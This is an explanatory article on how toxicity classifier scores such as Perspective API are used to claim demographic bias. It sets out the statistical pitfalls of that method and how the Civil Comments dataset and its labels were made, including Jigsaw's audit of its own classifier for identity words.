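# Toxicity scores as a measure of demographic bias, and the Civil Comments dataset

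## How a toxicity score is turned into a claim about bias

A toxicity score is a computer model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. News sites and social platforms use these scores to sort comments for moderators. Researchers also use them to look for demographic bias, which is a systematic and unjustified difference in how a system treats or portrays groups defined by traits such as race, gender, religion or sexual orientation. For example, they compare the scores of texts about women and texts about men, or of a chatbot's replies before and after a change, and treat a difference as a sign of bias.

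Two products of Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, recur in this research. Perspective API is a free scoring service that opened in 2017 and closes on 31 December 2026. Civil Comments is a public collection of about two million comments from news sites, with human toxicity ratings used to train and test classifiers. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to score the output of language models or flag prompts to them, and 29 used it to filter training text for such models.

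### What a toxicity classifier takes in and returns

To train a toxicity classifier, paid raters read comments and mark the ones they find toxic. Training adjusts the model until its output for each comment is close to the raters' verdict, and the model can then score text that nobody has rated. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research initiative behind Perspective, describes the toxicity score as a measure of how similar a comment is to comments that people have called toxic. In Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API*, a user submits one comment and gets back a score of 0.9 out of 1.0.

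Perspective scores only the text. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, it has no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. A slur that a group has reclaimed therefore gets the same score when friends use it with each other as when an attacker uses it.

Hartmann and colleagues reject reading a Perspective score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a reader would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, a mix far from that of any real comment section. Perspective's documentation, in a passage that a user posted on GitHub, does call the score a probability. Treating scores as probabilities can produce large errors. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated 20,000 items, 20% of them in the class of interest, with scores from a classifier that separated the two classes well. Adding up the raw scores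 as if they were probabilities gave an estimate of 39.7%. When they first used a labelled sample to estimate the probability corresponding to each score, the result was 20.4%.

A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. The commenting software Talk has a default threshold of 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Someone whose comment scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the second attempt is also above the threshold, it goes to a moderator. In the GitHub thread about an open classifier, the suggested starting point is 0.7. Several metrics for language models use 0.5. The flag rate is the share of texts that score above the threshold. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless texts but misses more toxic ones, and no threshold avoids both errors unless the classifier is perfect. A threshold also discards information, since scores of 0.71 and 0.99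 count the same when the threshold is 0.7. Wu and Resnick warn that this alone can make estimates wrong when one set of texts has more scores near the threshold than another.

### Toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and bias

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion. "Only an idiot would park there" fits this definition but isn't about any demographic group. Hate speech targets people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion, and can be calm or even scholarly in tone. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, which differs from toxicity because an obituary is negative but courteous and mockery can be toxic even when it is cheerful.

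Demographic bias is a pattern of treatment across groups, unlike toxicity, which can be found in a single comment. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the social biases of language systems into nine harms, including toxicity, stereotyping, misrepresentation, erasure and direct discrimination. It defines toxicity more narrowly than Jigsaw does, as offensive language that attacks or incites hatred against a social group. A researcher who uses this definition but measures with Perspective is measuring something broader, because Perspective scores rudeness to anyone.

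### From a gap in scores to a claim of bias

A researcher assembles two sets of texts, which may concern two groups or come from one system before and after a change. A classifier scores every text for toxicity. The researcher summarises each set as a mean score or a flag rate, and calls the difference between the two figures bias. Gallegos and colleagues give the general rule for language models that prompts differing only in the social group they name should lead to outputs that the classifier rates alike.

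Four assumptions carry the argument from the gap to the bias:

- The classifier errs equally often on both sets.
- The gold labels, the human verdicts that count as correct, mean the same for both.
- A real difference in toxicity comes from the system under test, and not from the topic or the source of the texts.
- The bias in question shows itself as toxicity.

### What unequal errors do to the gap

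The assumption about errors is the one that algebra can settle. Let p be the base rate, the true share of toxic texts about a group. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Flagged texts are either toxic ones it caught or harmless ones it got wrong, so the flag rate q of group g is

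q_g = TPR_g · p_g + FPR_g · (1 − p_g)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for an imperfect disease test, as in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

To see what a gap between groups a and b consists of, imagine that the classifier treated a's texts with the error rates it has on b's. The flag rate would then be TPR_b · p_a + FPR_b · (1 − p_a). Adding and subtracting this quantity splits the gap in three:

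q_a − q_b = (TPR_b − FPR_b)(p_a − p_b) + p_a(TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a)(FPR_a − FPR_b)

The term with p_a − p_b is the real difference in toxicity, shrunk because the classifier is imperfect. The term with TPR_a − TPR_b appears when the classifier flags toxic texts about one group more often than toxic texts about the other. The term with FPR_a − FPR_b appears when it does the same with harmless texts. If the error rates are equal for the two groups, only the first term remains, and the measured gap at least has the right sign as long as the classifier flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones.

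Now suppose that 3% of the texts about each group are toxic and that the classifier flags 80% of these, but that it also wrongly flags 8% of the harmless texts about group a and 2% of those about group b. Out of 1,000 texts about each group, 30 are toxic, and the classifier flags 24 of them. It also flags about 78 of the 970 harmless texts about group a and about 19 of the 970 about group b. The flag rates are therefore 10.2% and 4.3%. Texts about group a look more than twice as toxic, but the whole gap comes from the classifier's false flags.

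False positives matter so much here because toxic texts are rare. If 3% of each group's texts are toxic, the gap between the groups' flag rates reflects 97% of any difference in false-positive rate but only 3% of any difference in true-positive rate. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, for both groups. If the share of toxic texts in one group doubles from 3% to 6%, that group's flag rate rises by 2.3 percentage points. If both groups stay at 3%, a 2.4-point difference in false-positive rate produces the same gap, while producing it through the true-positive rate would take a 78-point difference.

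Researchers can undo the distortion if they know the error rates. Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which returns the correct 3% for both groups in the example. But each group needs its own rates, so a single accuracy figure for the whole classifier doesn't help. Using group b's false-positive rate in the correction for group a gives an estimate of 10.5%, slightly further from the true value than the raw flag rate.

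Uneven errors of this kind occur in real data. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) ran Perspective in November 2022 on 448,000 Civil Comments that had human labels. Perspective agreed with the majority of raters 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments that mentioned a racial or ethnic identity more often than others. The correlation was only 0.12, yet the team showed that errors this slight can still mislead. They modeled how toxicity relates to identity mentions and the number of likes, and found that likes had a small negative effect on toxicity when they used Perspective's labels but no detectable effect when they used the human labels. Of the 48 published studies they reviewed that relied on automatic text classifiers, one corrected for such errors.

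"The classifier works equally well on both sets" can mean that toxic texts get the same spread of scores in both sets, and so do harmless texts, which makes the true and false positive rates equal at every threshold. It can also mean that a score of 0.8 corresponds to the same chance of being toxic in both. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy both conditions, so a researcher who corrects the scores has to pick one. Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when the researcher picks the wrong one. With a weak classifier, the estimate was 98% positive for a set that was really 33% positive. The errors were smaller with a strong classifier, which gave estimates of 53% in one run and 63% in another when the true figure was 60%.

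### Labels, topics and polite bias

Everything in the formula depends on the gold label. A false positive is a text that the classifier flags but the raters did not. If raters wrongly mark harmless phrases from one group's dialect as toxic, a classifier that reproduces their labels will show no excess of false positives, and their error will be included in p, where it looks like real toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some respect on 85% of comments, and their judgements depended partly on their own experience of harassment.

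Even with perfect labels and a perfect classifier, a real gap in toxicity can have nothing to do with the system under test. After calibrating Perspective against human labels for each platform, Wu and Resnick estimated that the public would find 12.9% of YouTube comments on news topics in 2022 toxic, compared with 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. Someone who collected texts about Muslims from YouTube and texts about Christians from Reddit could find a five-point gap caused only by the difference between platforms. Differences in topic can also create a gap. If an update leads a chatbot to talk more about crime and less about cooking, its replies may become harsher for every group. Changing only the group's name in the prompt removes much of this effect, but not all, because an accurate history of one group may contain more persecution than an accurate history of another.

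The assumption that bias shows up as toxicity also fails when biased text is not toxic. Suppose a language model writes job references. It describes Maria as warm and always happy to help; it describes Mark, who has the same record, as a brilliant analyst ready to lead a team. Neither description contains a rude word, so both would score near zero. Over thousands of letters, this pattern could keep women from getting jobs even though the toxicity gap stayed at zero. Gallegos and colleagues give a conversational example: a man says he is an autistic dad, and the system answers "I'm sorry to hear that". The reply sounds kind but treats autism as a misfortune. Perspective also misses much indirect hostility. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically overlooks hate speech that readers need background knowledge to recognise.

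### Construct validity

In the social sciences, construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what its users say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea into research on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a patient's need for care. Researchers must infer it from things they can observe, and the rule they use is its operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

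Their clearest example is software that some American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their future needs. Black patients had less access to care, and so had lower costs than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. The conclusion about need could be wrong even if the cost figures were accurate.

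A bias claim built on toxicity scores can go wrong in two places, because it uses the score to measure toxicity and then uses the toxicity gap to measure bias. Better classifiers improve only the first step. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, several of which can serve as checks. Content validity means that the measure covers the whole construct, which a toxicity score cannot do for bias if stereotypes can be polite. Discriminant validity means that the measure does not also pick up something else, such as the mere mention of a group. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, though Jacobs and Wallach add that agreement is worth little when the other measure has the same flaw. By that standard, a classifier's success on comments labelled under the same scheme as its training data is weak evidence.

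They treat validity as a matter of degree that also depends on how a score is used. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their framework to language models that grade other models' output, also stresses that validity depends on context. A score that ranks comments well enough for a moderator may be useless for comparing two bodies of text.

In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had people rate 219 excerpts from three American news programmes on a scale from 1 (civil) to 10 (uncivil). They also scored the same excerpts with Perspective.

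| Programme | Mean human rating (1–10) | Mean Perspective score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hannity (Fox News) | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| The Rachel Maddow Show (MSNBC) | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| PBS NewsHour | 3.87 | 0.17 |

People found PBS the most civil of the three, but Perspective rated it as more uncivil than MSNBC, and the difference was statistically significant. This was partly because Perspective missed MSNBC's incivility, which was often sarcastic. It gave scores between 0.10 and 0.15 to excerpts that people rated 7.5 or higher. PBS also had many more segments with words such as "Muslim", "gay", "women" and "killed", which could raise the score of even a neutral sentence like "We wrote WORD on the page" to 0.5 or above. Incivility is a broader notion than toxicity, and Perspective was built for online comments, so this was a hard test. But Perspective has also performed poorly in later work on text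 from online platforms. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study of tweets by members of Congress in which Perspective, at its best threshold, reached an F1 score of 0.33 against human judgements of incivility. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

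## The Civil Comments corpus and how its labels were made

A classifier's error rates depend on which human labels researchers treat as correct, and many of those labels come from Civil Comments. The corpus is named after a company that supplied news sites with a commenting plugin. The comments appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

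The National Catholic Reporter's *A note to our commenting community* describes one client's experience with the plugin. In about 14 months, some 3,800 people registered and posted about 125,000 comments, an average of 33 each. Users did part of the moderating by judging one another's comments. The editors preferred the system to any other they had tried, but the company behind it spent most of a year looking for new funding, found none and closed in December 2017. If all 125,000 comments entered the corpus, the newspaper supplied about 6% of it, and probably a larger share of the comments about religion. The corpus's content about any group therefore depends on which sites bought the plugin and what they were reporting at the time. The comments are also about ten years old, so newer slurs and coded terms are missing.

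When the company closed, it opened its archive of public comments to researchers. The licence for the deposit, Civil Research Data's *data.json* (2018), lets anyone use it for any purpose. The deposit includes article numbers, timestamps and the "civility" labels that commenters gave each other, but no user ids, so researchers can't tell who wrote a comment, or even whether two comments have the same author.

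Jigsaw paid raters to label the comments for toxicity and released them for a 2019 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The training file has 1,804,874 comments and the two test files have 97,320 each. Papers give the size of the corpus as 1.8 million or 2 million comments, depending on whether the test files are included.

The release also records whether the commenting platform approved or rejected each comment, separately from Jigsaw's labels. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* shows the first comment in the training file, a friendly note that ends "Really great idea, well done!" None of its four raters called it toxic, but the platform had rejected it.

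### The question the raters answered

Each rater read a comment on its own, without the comment it replied to, and chose one of four answers: very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. According to the definitions reproduced in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a very toxic comment is very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful and very likely to make you leave a discussion. A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to make you leave. The other two answers have no definition. Jigsaw reused guidelines it had written for an earlier project on Wikipedia discussions, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the labelled corpus.

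Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the labelling scheme accepted either condition alone, so Perspective learned from labels that don't match its published definition. A GitHub copy of Jigsaw's description of an earlier competition also joins the conditions with "or", describing toxic comments as "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". But the four answers, as Yue and Vance give them, combine the two conditions like the public definition. The raters may have worked from instructions that conflicted on whether both conditions were required, and a vote of "toxic" doesn't show which condition the rater had in mind.

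A polite comment arguing that gay couples should not be allowed to adopt might well make gay readers leave the discussion, though it contains no rude word. A comment that calls a football referee a clown is rude, but few people would leave over it. Both comments are toxic if it is enough for a comment to be either rude or likely to make people leave, and neither is toxic if it must be both. The first kind matters most for research on bias, because polite hostility to a group could be labeled toxic or not depending on which rule is used.

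The answer options also describe what would make *you* leave a discussion, whereas the public definition is about people in general. A rater who enjoys arguments and one who avoids them can therefore honestly rate the same comment differently. It is also unclear whether toxicity drives readers away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds led users to spend less time on them.

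Without seeing the preceding comment, raters also had to guess whether a comment was ironic and who it was about. "They should all be locked up" reads differently in a reply about convicted fraudsters than in one about refugees. In a later release, about 10,000 of the comments have labels from raters who did see the preceding comment.

Raters also marked six subtypes of toxicity. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, counted how many comments in the whole corpus passed the usual threshold of half the raters for each label.

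| Label | Comments that pass the cut |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 159,782 |
| Insult | 118,079 |
| Identity attack | 14,761 |
| Obscene | 10,671 |
| Sexually explicit | 5,127 |
| Threat | 4,725 |
| Severe toxicity | 13 |

For every 100 toxic comments, the corpus contains about 74 insults and 9 identity attacks. A classifier trained on it therefore learns mostly to detect insults, and hostility to demographic groups is a small part of what it learns. A researcher who mainly wants to study attacks on groups could use the identity-attack label, but would have less than a tenth as many positive examples as the toxicity label provides.

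### From votes to a label

Jigsaw published each comment's toxicity label as the fraction of its raters who answered "toxic" or "very toxic", counting both answers equally. For example, a dataset page on Hugging Face includes the comment "haha you guys are a bunch of losers" with a toxicity of 0.893617, which is 42 votes out of 47. Raters who answer "hard to say" are included in the total, so that answer lowers the fraction as much as "not toxic" does.

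Most researchers then convert the fraction into a gold label using a threshold of one half. A comment is labeled toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, so a tie counts as toxic. A comment that one rater in four found toxic gets the same label as one that no rater found toxic. Yue and Vance found that a quarter of the comments below the threshold had at least one vote for toxicity or one of its subtypes.

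In the 1.25 million comments that Yue and Vance analysed, the median number of raters was four, and 66% of comments had exactly four. According to Jigsaw, as reported by VentureBeat, 3 to 10 people rated each comment, and some comments had as many as thousands of raters. Papers often state incorrectly that ten raters judged each comment, as Duchêne and colleagues do. Ten is the top of the range Jigsaw gave. It is also the number of ratings per comment in an older Jigsaw corpus of personal attacks on Wikipedia, which Jigsaw's *Research* page lists, so writers may have confused the two corpora.

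The number matters because a small panel can easily reach a verdict that a larger one would not. Suppose that each rater independently has a probability p of calling a certain comment toxic. With n raters, the chance that the comment gets a toxic gold label is the chance of at least n/2 toxic votes:

P(toxic label) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from n/2 up to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. For four raters and p = 0.3, the terms for two, three and four toxic votes are 0.265, 0.076 and 0.008, which add up to 0.35. For ten raters the sum is 0.15.

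| Chance that one rater calls the comment toxic | Toxic label with 4 raters | Toxic label with 10 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 35% | 15% |
| 50% | 69% | 62% |
| 70% | 92% | 95% |

If 30% of people find a comment toxic, a majority rule should label it non-toxic, but a panel of four would label it toxic about 35% of the time. Most of these errors come from ties, which count as toxic and would occur in 26% of panels. Counting ties as non-toxic would reduce the error rate to 8%, but panels would then miss more comments that most people find toxic.

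Differences in the number of raters per comment could create a gap between groups. If comments about two groups are equally offensive, each rater might have a 30% chance of voting any of them toxic. With four raters for each comment about one group and ten for each comment about the other, 35% of the first set and 15% of the second will count as toxic. Jigsaw varied the number of raters, partly to improve accuracy. Researchers can check for this problem because the release gives the number of raters for each comment. Averaging the vote fractions instead of counting gold labels avoids it, since the expected fraction in this example is 30% for any number of raters.

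To measure how much raters disagree, Yue and Vance drew one rater at random for each comment and compared that person's answer with the majority of the others. The single rater flagged 59.5% of the comments that the others called toxic and 6.5% of those they did not. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43. Borkan and colleagues' measures of classifier bias assume that the labels are reliable. They acknowledge that this is a significant assumption and partly defend it by pointing to the large number of ratings behind each label, but that defence is weak for a typical comment, which has four ratings.

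Label noise can also change a study's results. When Yue and Vance used all the raters' votes, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. With one rater per comment, the figure fell to 1.63. Random rating errors had hidden much of the association, and they can also hide a real difference between groups.

### What is known about the raters

Almost 9,000 people rated the comments, according to VentureBeat. Two million comments with four ratings each make eight million ratings, or roughly 900 per rater. After the competition, Jigsaw released the individual ratings as well as the fractions, so researchers can study how raters differ and try other ways of combining their ratings. Jigsaw's engineers suggested that giving more weight to raters with relevant expertise or background might improve the labels, but left the idea for later work.

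Far less is public about who the raters were. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw did not document the raters' demographics or the labelling procedure. The "Who are the annotators?" section of Hugging Face's dataset card is still a placeholder asking for more information. Researchers therefore cannot check whether women and men rated comments about women differently, or whether the raters knew the politics and slang of the places where the news sites operated.

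With panels this small, the make-up of the pool matters a good deal. If 5% of the raters belonged to a minority and Jigsaw assigned raters at random, 81% of four-person panels would include no member of that minority. Comments attacking the group would then mostly get their labels from people whom the comments did not target, answering a question about what would make them personally leave. To find out how much this matters, researchers have had to recruit new raters whose identities they know, as Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues did in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*

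### The identity labels

For part of the corpus, raters also recorded which demographic groups a comment mentions. Borkan and colleagues describe questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", which raters answered by choosing from a list. The released data have 24 identity labels covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Five of the 24 are catch-alls such as "other religion". As with toxicity, each label's value is the share of raters who chose it, and researchers usually convert it to a yes-or-no label using a threshold of one half.

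People can recognise mentions of a group that a keyword search would miss. Borkan and colleagues give the examples of "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". But they kept the list of groups short so that raters could use it accurately and each group would have enough comments for analysis. Groups defined by nationality, caste or age have no label. The list also doesn't subdivide groups, so comments about Sunni and Shia Muslims get the same label.

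About 450,000 comments, or 22% of the corpus, have identity labels (exactly 448,000 in TensorFlow's version). The identity fields for the rest are blank because nobody checked those comments, so a blank doesn't mean the comment mentions no group. An analyst who fills the blanks with zeros will put many comments about women, Muslims or gay people into the comparison set, which is supposed to contain only comments that mention no identity group.

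The comments labelled for identity are not a random sample. Most comments mention none of the listed groups, so to save raters time, Jigsaw used models from earlier rounds of identity labelling to choose some of the comments they would label. The number of comments about a group in the corpus therefore doesn't show how often people discussed it.

This selection could also shift the share of toxic comments. Suppose that 10,000 comments mention gay people. Half use the word "gay", and 20% of these are toxic. The other half use indirect phrases such as "same-sex marriage", and 10% of these are toxic. The true base rate is 15%. If the model finds 90% of the direct mentions but only 30% of the indirect ones, raters will see 6,000 comments, of which 1,050 are toxic, a base rate of 17.5%. With different numbers, the base rate among the rated comments could be too low instead. Borkan and colleagues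 do not report how many comments the models picked or which kinds they picked most often, so the size and direction of the shift are unknown.

### What the base rates can and cannot mean

Borkan and colleagues give the share of toxic comments for five identity labels and for the training file as a whole:

| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Any subject (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
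| Women (female) | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men (male) | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

Duchêne and colleagues, who include the test files, get nearly the same figures, 28.3% for homosexual people and 8.0% overall. This only checks the arithmetic, because the extra comments come from the same sites and the same labelling process.

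Comments that mention heterosexual people are toxic nearly three times as often as comments in general, although heterosexual people seldom face abuse for their orientation. This is probably because people mostly bring up heterosexuality in arguments about sexuality, which are heated whoever the target is. The table therefore may not show which groups receive the most abuse. The same comment can also count in several rows. One that compares gay and straight couples counts under both orientations, and one about gay men can count under "male" as well.

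The toxicity label doesn't record whom a comment attacks. "Anyone who bullies a gay kid is scum" mentions gay people and insults their bullies, and raters could fairly call it toxic. It would count toward the 28.4%, along with comments that attack gay people directly. The identity-attack label helps separate the two cases, but when a comment mentions more than one group, the label doesn't record which one the comment attacks.

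The table also doesn't show who wrote the comments, and the archive has no user ids or information about the commenters' gender, race or sexuality. The figure of 13.7% describes comments that mention women, many of which men presumably wrote. It is not evidence that women write less toxic comments than men, or that a classifier flags female authors less often than male ones. Studying how a classifier treats a group's speech requires data in which the researcher knows who the speakers are.

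Some of the differences between groups could be chance. If the comments were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points for transgender people and 2.3 for heterosexual people, too wide to be sure of their order in the table. The true margins are probably wider, because one user may have written many comments and one article may have drawn hundreds. The gap between men and women is only 1.3 points, but with about 50,000 comments each it is unlikely to be chance. It could still come from the topics, since stories about crime and politics may bring up men more often and also attract angrier comments.

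Even the 8.0% for all comments is an imperfect baseline for the group figures. It covers the whole training file, including more than a million comments that nobody checked for identity mentions, while the group figures come from the selected subset. A better baseline would be the comments that raters checked and found to mention no group.

The base rates are still useful as a description of the data. Raters called comments that mention homosexual people toxic about 3.5 times as often as comments in general, and anyone who trains or tests a classifier on the corpus must account for that imbalance. During training, a model can lower its error by raising the score of any comment containing the word "gay". Borkan and colleagues designed their bias metrics to detect this fault.

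## Jigsaw's audit of its own classifier for identity words

Jigsaw found that its own early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Its researchers published the failure, a remedy and a set of bias metrics, and the company later ran a public competition on the problem. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers. They add that it left Perspective's failures unusually well documented, so a long list of known faults doesn't show that Perspective is worse than services outsiders can't inspect.

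### How a word became evidence of toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the high scores to the training data. Their classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in a sample from the same source were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

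P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) · P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The same calculation gives very different results for other words. The last column is approximate, because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
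| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so the word alone was a good predictor of the label. The model could use the surrounding words, but the data had too few harmless comments containing "gay" to force it to do so. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the imbalance was largest among short comments, so a sentence like "I am a gay man" was especially likely to get a high score.

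The same fault appears when one word is changed. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers classified "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

Dixon and colleagues separate bias in a model's scores from unfairness in how people use them. If a website automatically removes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to discuss gay people. If the website sends high-scoring comments to moderators first, it may publish those comments sooner than others. If moderators release all the comments together, the biased scores may harm no one. A researcher who averages the scores cannot avoid the bias, because every inflated score raises the group's mean.

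### The template test and the added examples

An ordinary test set contains too few harmless sentences about each group to measure the problem well, so the team wrote sentence templates and filled them with about 50 identity words. For example, "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever word goes in, and "I hate all [word]" is toxic. The templates produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Because the sentences are otherwise the same for every group, a difference in error rates between groups must come from the identity word.

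For each word with a marked imbalance, the team added passages containing the word from Wikipedia articles until the toxic share of texts with that word matched the share in the whole dataset within each range of text lengths. They assumed that article text was non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. The team added 4,620 texts in total, less than 4% of the original training set. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages to rule out the possibility that any extra data would help.

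They measured unevenness by adding up how far each word's false-positive rate lay from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, summed over every identity word t

The total was 74.1 for the original model, 77.7 for the control and 52.9 for the model with the targeted examples. The total for a single model can't reach 74 with only fifty or so words, so the figures presumably combine the ten training runs of each version. If so, a word's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points in the original model and 10 or 11 points in the model with the targeted examples. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

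This small, easy addition removed slightly less than a third of the unevenness. But someone has to list the affected words in advance, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suited to words with many meanings, such as "white" and "black".

### Metrics for a shift in scores

False-positive rates depend on the threshold. To avoid choosing one, Borkan and colleagues built their metrics on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and random scores would give 0.5. Dixon's team had used a "pinned" AUC, calculated on an equal mix of comments about one group and comments from the whole dataset, but it was unreliable for comparing groups with different base rates.

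The newer metrics divide the comments into those that mention a group (the subgroup) and the rest (the background). Each metric compares toxic comments with harmless ones, but the metrics differ in which of these sets the toxic and harmless comments come from.

| Metric | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
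| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments about the group often outscore toxic comments about other things |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the group often score below harmless comments about other things |

BPSN AUC is the metric that detects the "I am a gay man" problem. For example, suppose three toxic background comments score 0.5, 0.65 and 0.9, and three harmless comments about a group score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Pairing each toxic comment with each harmless one gives nine pairs. The harmless comment at 0.2 scores below all three toxic ones, the one at 0.6 scores below two, and the one at 0.7 scores below one. Six of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. A threshold of 0.55 would miss one toxic comment and flag two harmless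 ones, and no other threshold would classify all six comments correctly.

Subgroup AUC can still be perfect. If the toxic comments about the group scored 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95, the classifier would rank every comment about the group correctly, but its scores for the group would be too high compared with its scores for other comments.

The Average Equality Gap (AEG) compares comments with the same label. For non-toxic comments it is

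Negative AEG = 1/2 − P(a background non-toxic comment outscores a subgroup non-toxic comment)

Negative AEG runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means neither set tends to score higher, and a value above zero means harmless comments about the group tend to score higher than other harmless comments. Suppose the harmless background comments in the example score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. They score higher than the group's harmless comments in two of the nine pairs, so the Negative AEG is 0.5 − 0.22 = 0.28. Positive AEG is the same calculation for toxic comments.

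The AEG matters more than the AUCs to anyone who compares average scores. Borkan and colleagues simulated a classifier that scored everything about one group slightly too high. The shift was too small to push harmless comments about the group above toxic background comments, so the BPSN AUC was an excellent 0.99, but both AEGs were 0.42. A moderator could still choose one threshold that worked for everyone, but a researcher comparing the group's mean score with the background's would find a gap that came from the classifier.

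### What changed between the first and sixth versions

Borkan and colleagues applied the metrics to two versions of Perspective's toxicity model: TOXICITY@1, the original, and TOXICITY@6, which Jigsaw had built using the remedy of added examples. These are the results for some of the words in the template test:

| Word | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
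|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about another group more than half the time. Version 6 scored the toxic sentence higher in most such pairs. But the Negative AEG for "gay" barely changed. At 0.47, it meant that a harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless sentence about another group about 97% of the time. The remedy lowered the scores enough to put most of these sentences below the toxic ones, but left them well above other harmless sentences. For "black", the upward shift grew slightly.

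The team then tested both versions on Civil Comments. Among comments shorter than 100 characters, version 6 did better for most groups. In version 1, the scores of toxic and harmless short comments about homosexual people had overlapped almost completely, and version 6 gave the harmless ones lower scores. Results for comments about Black and Asian people didn't improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

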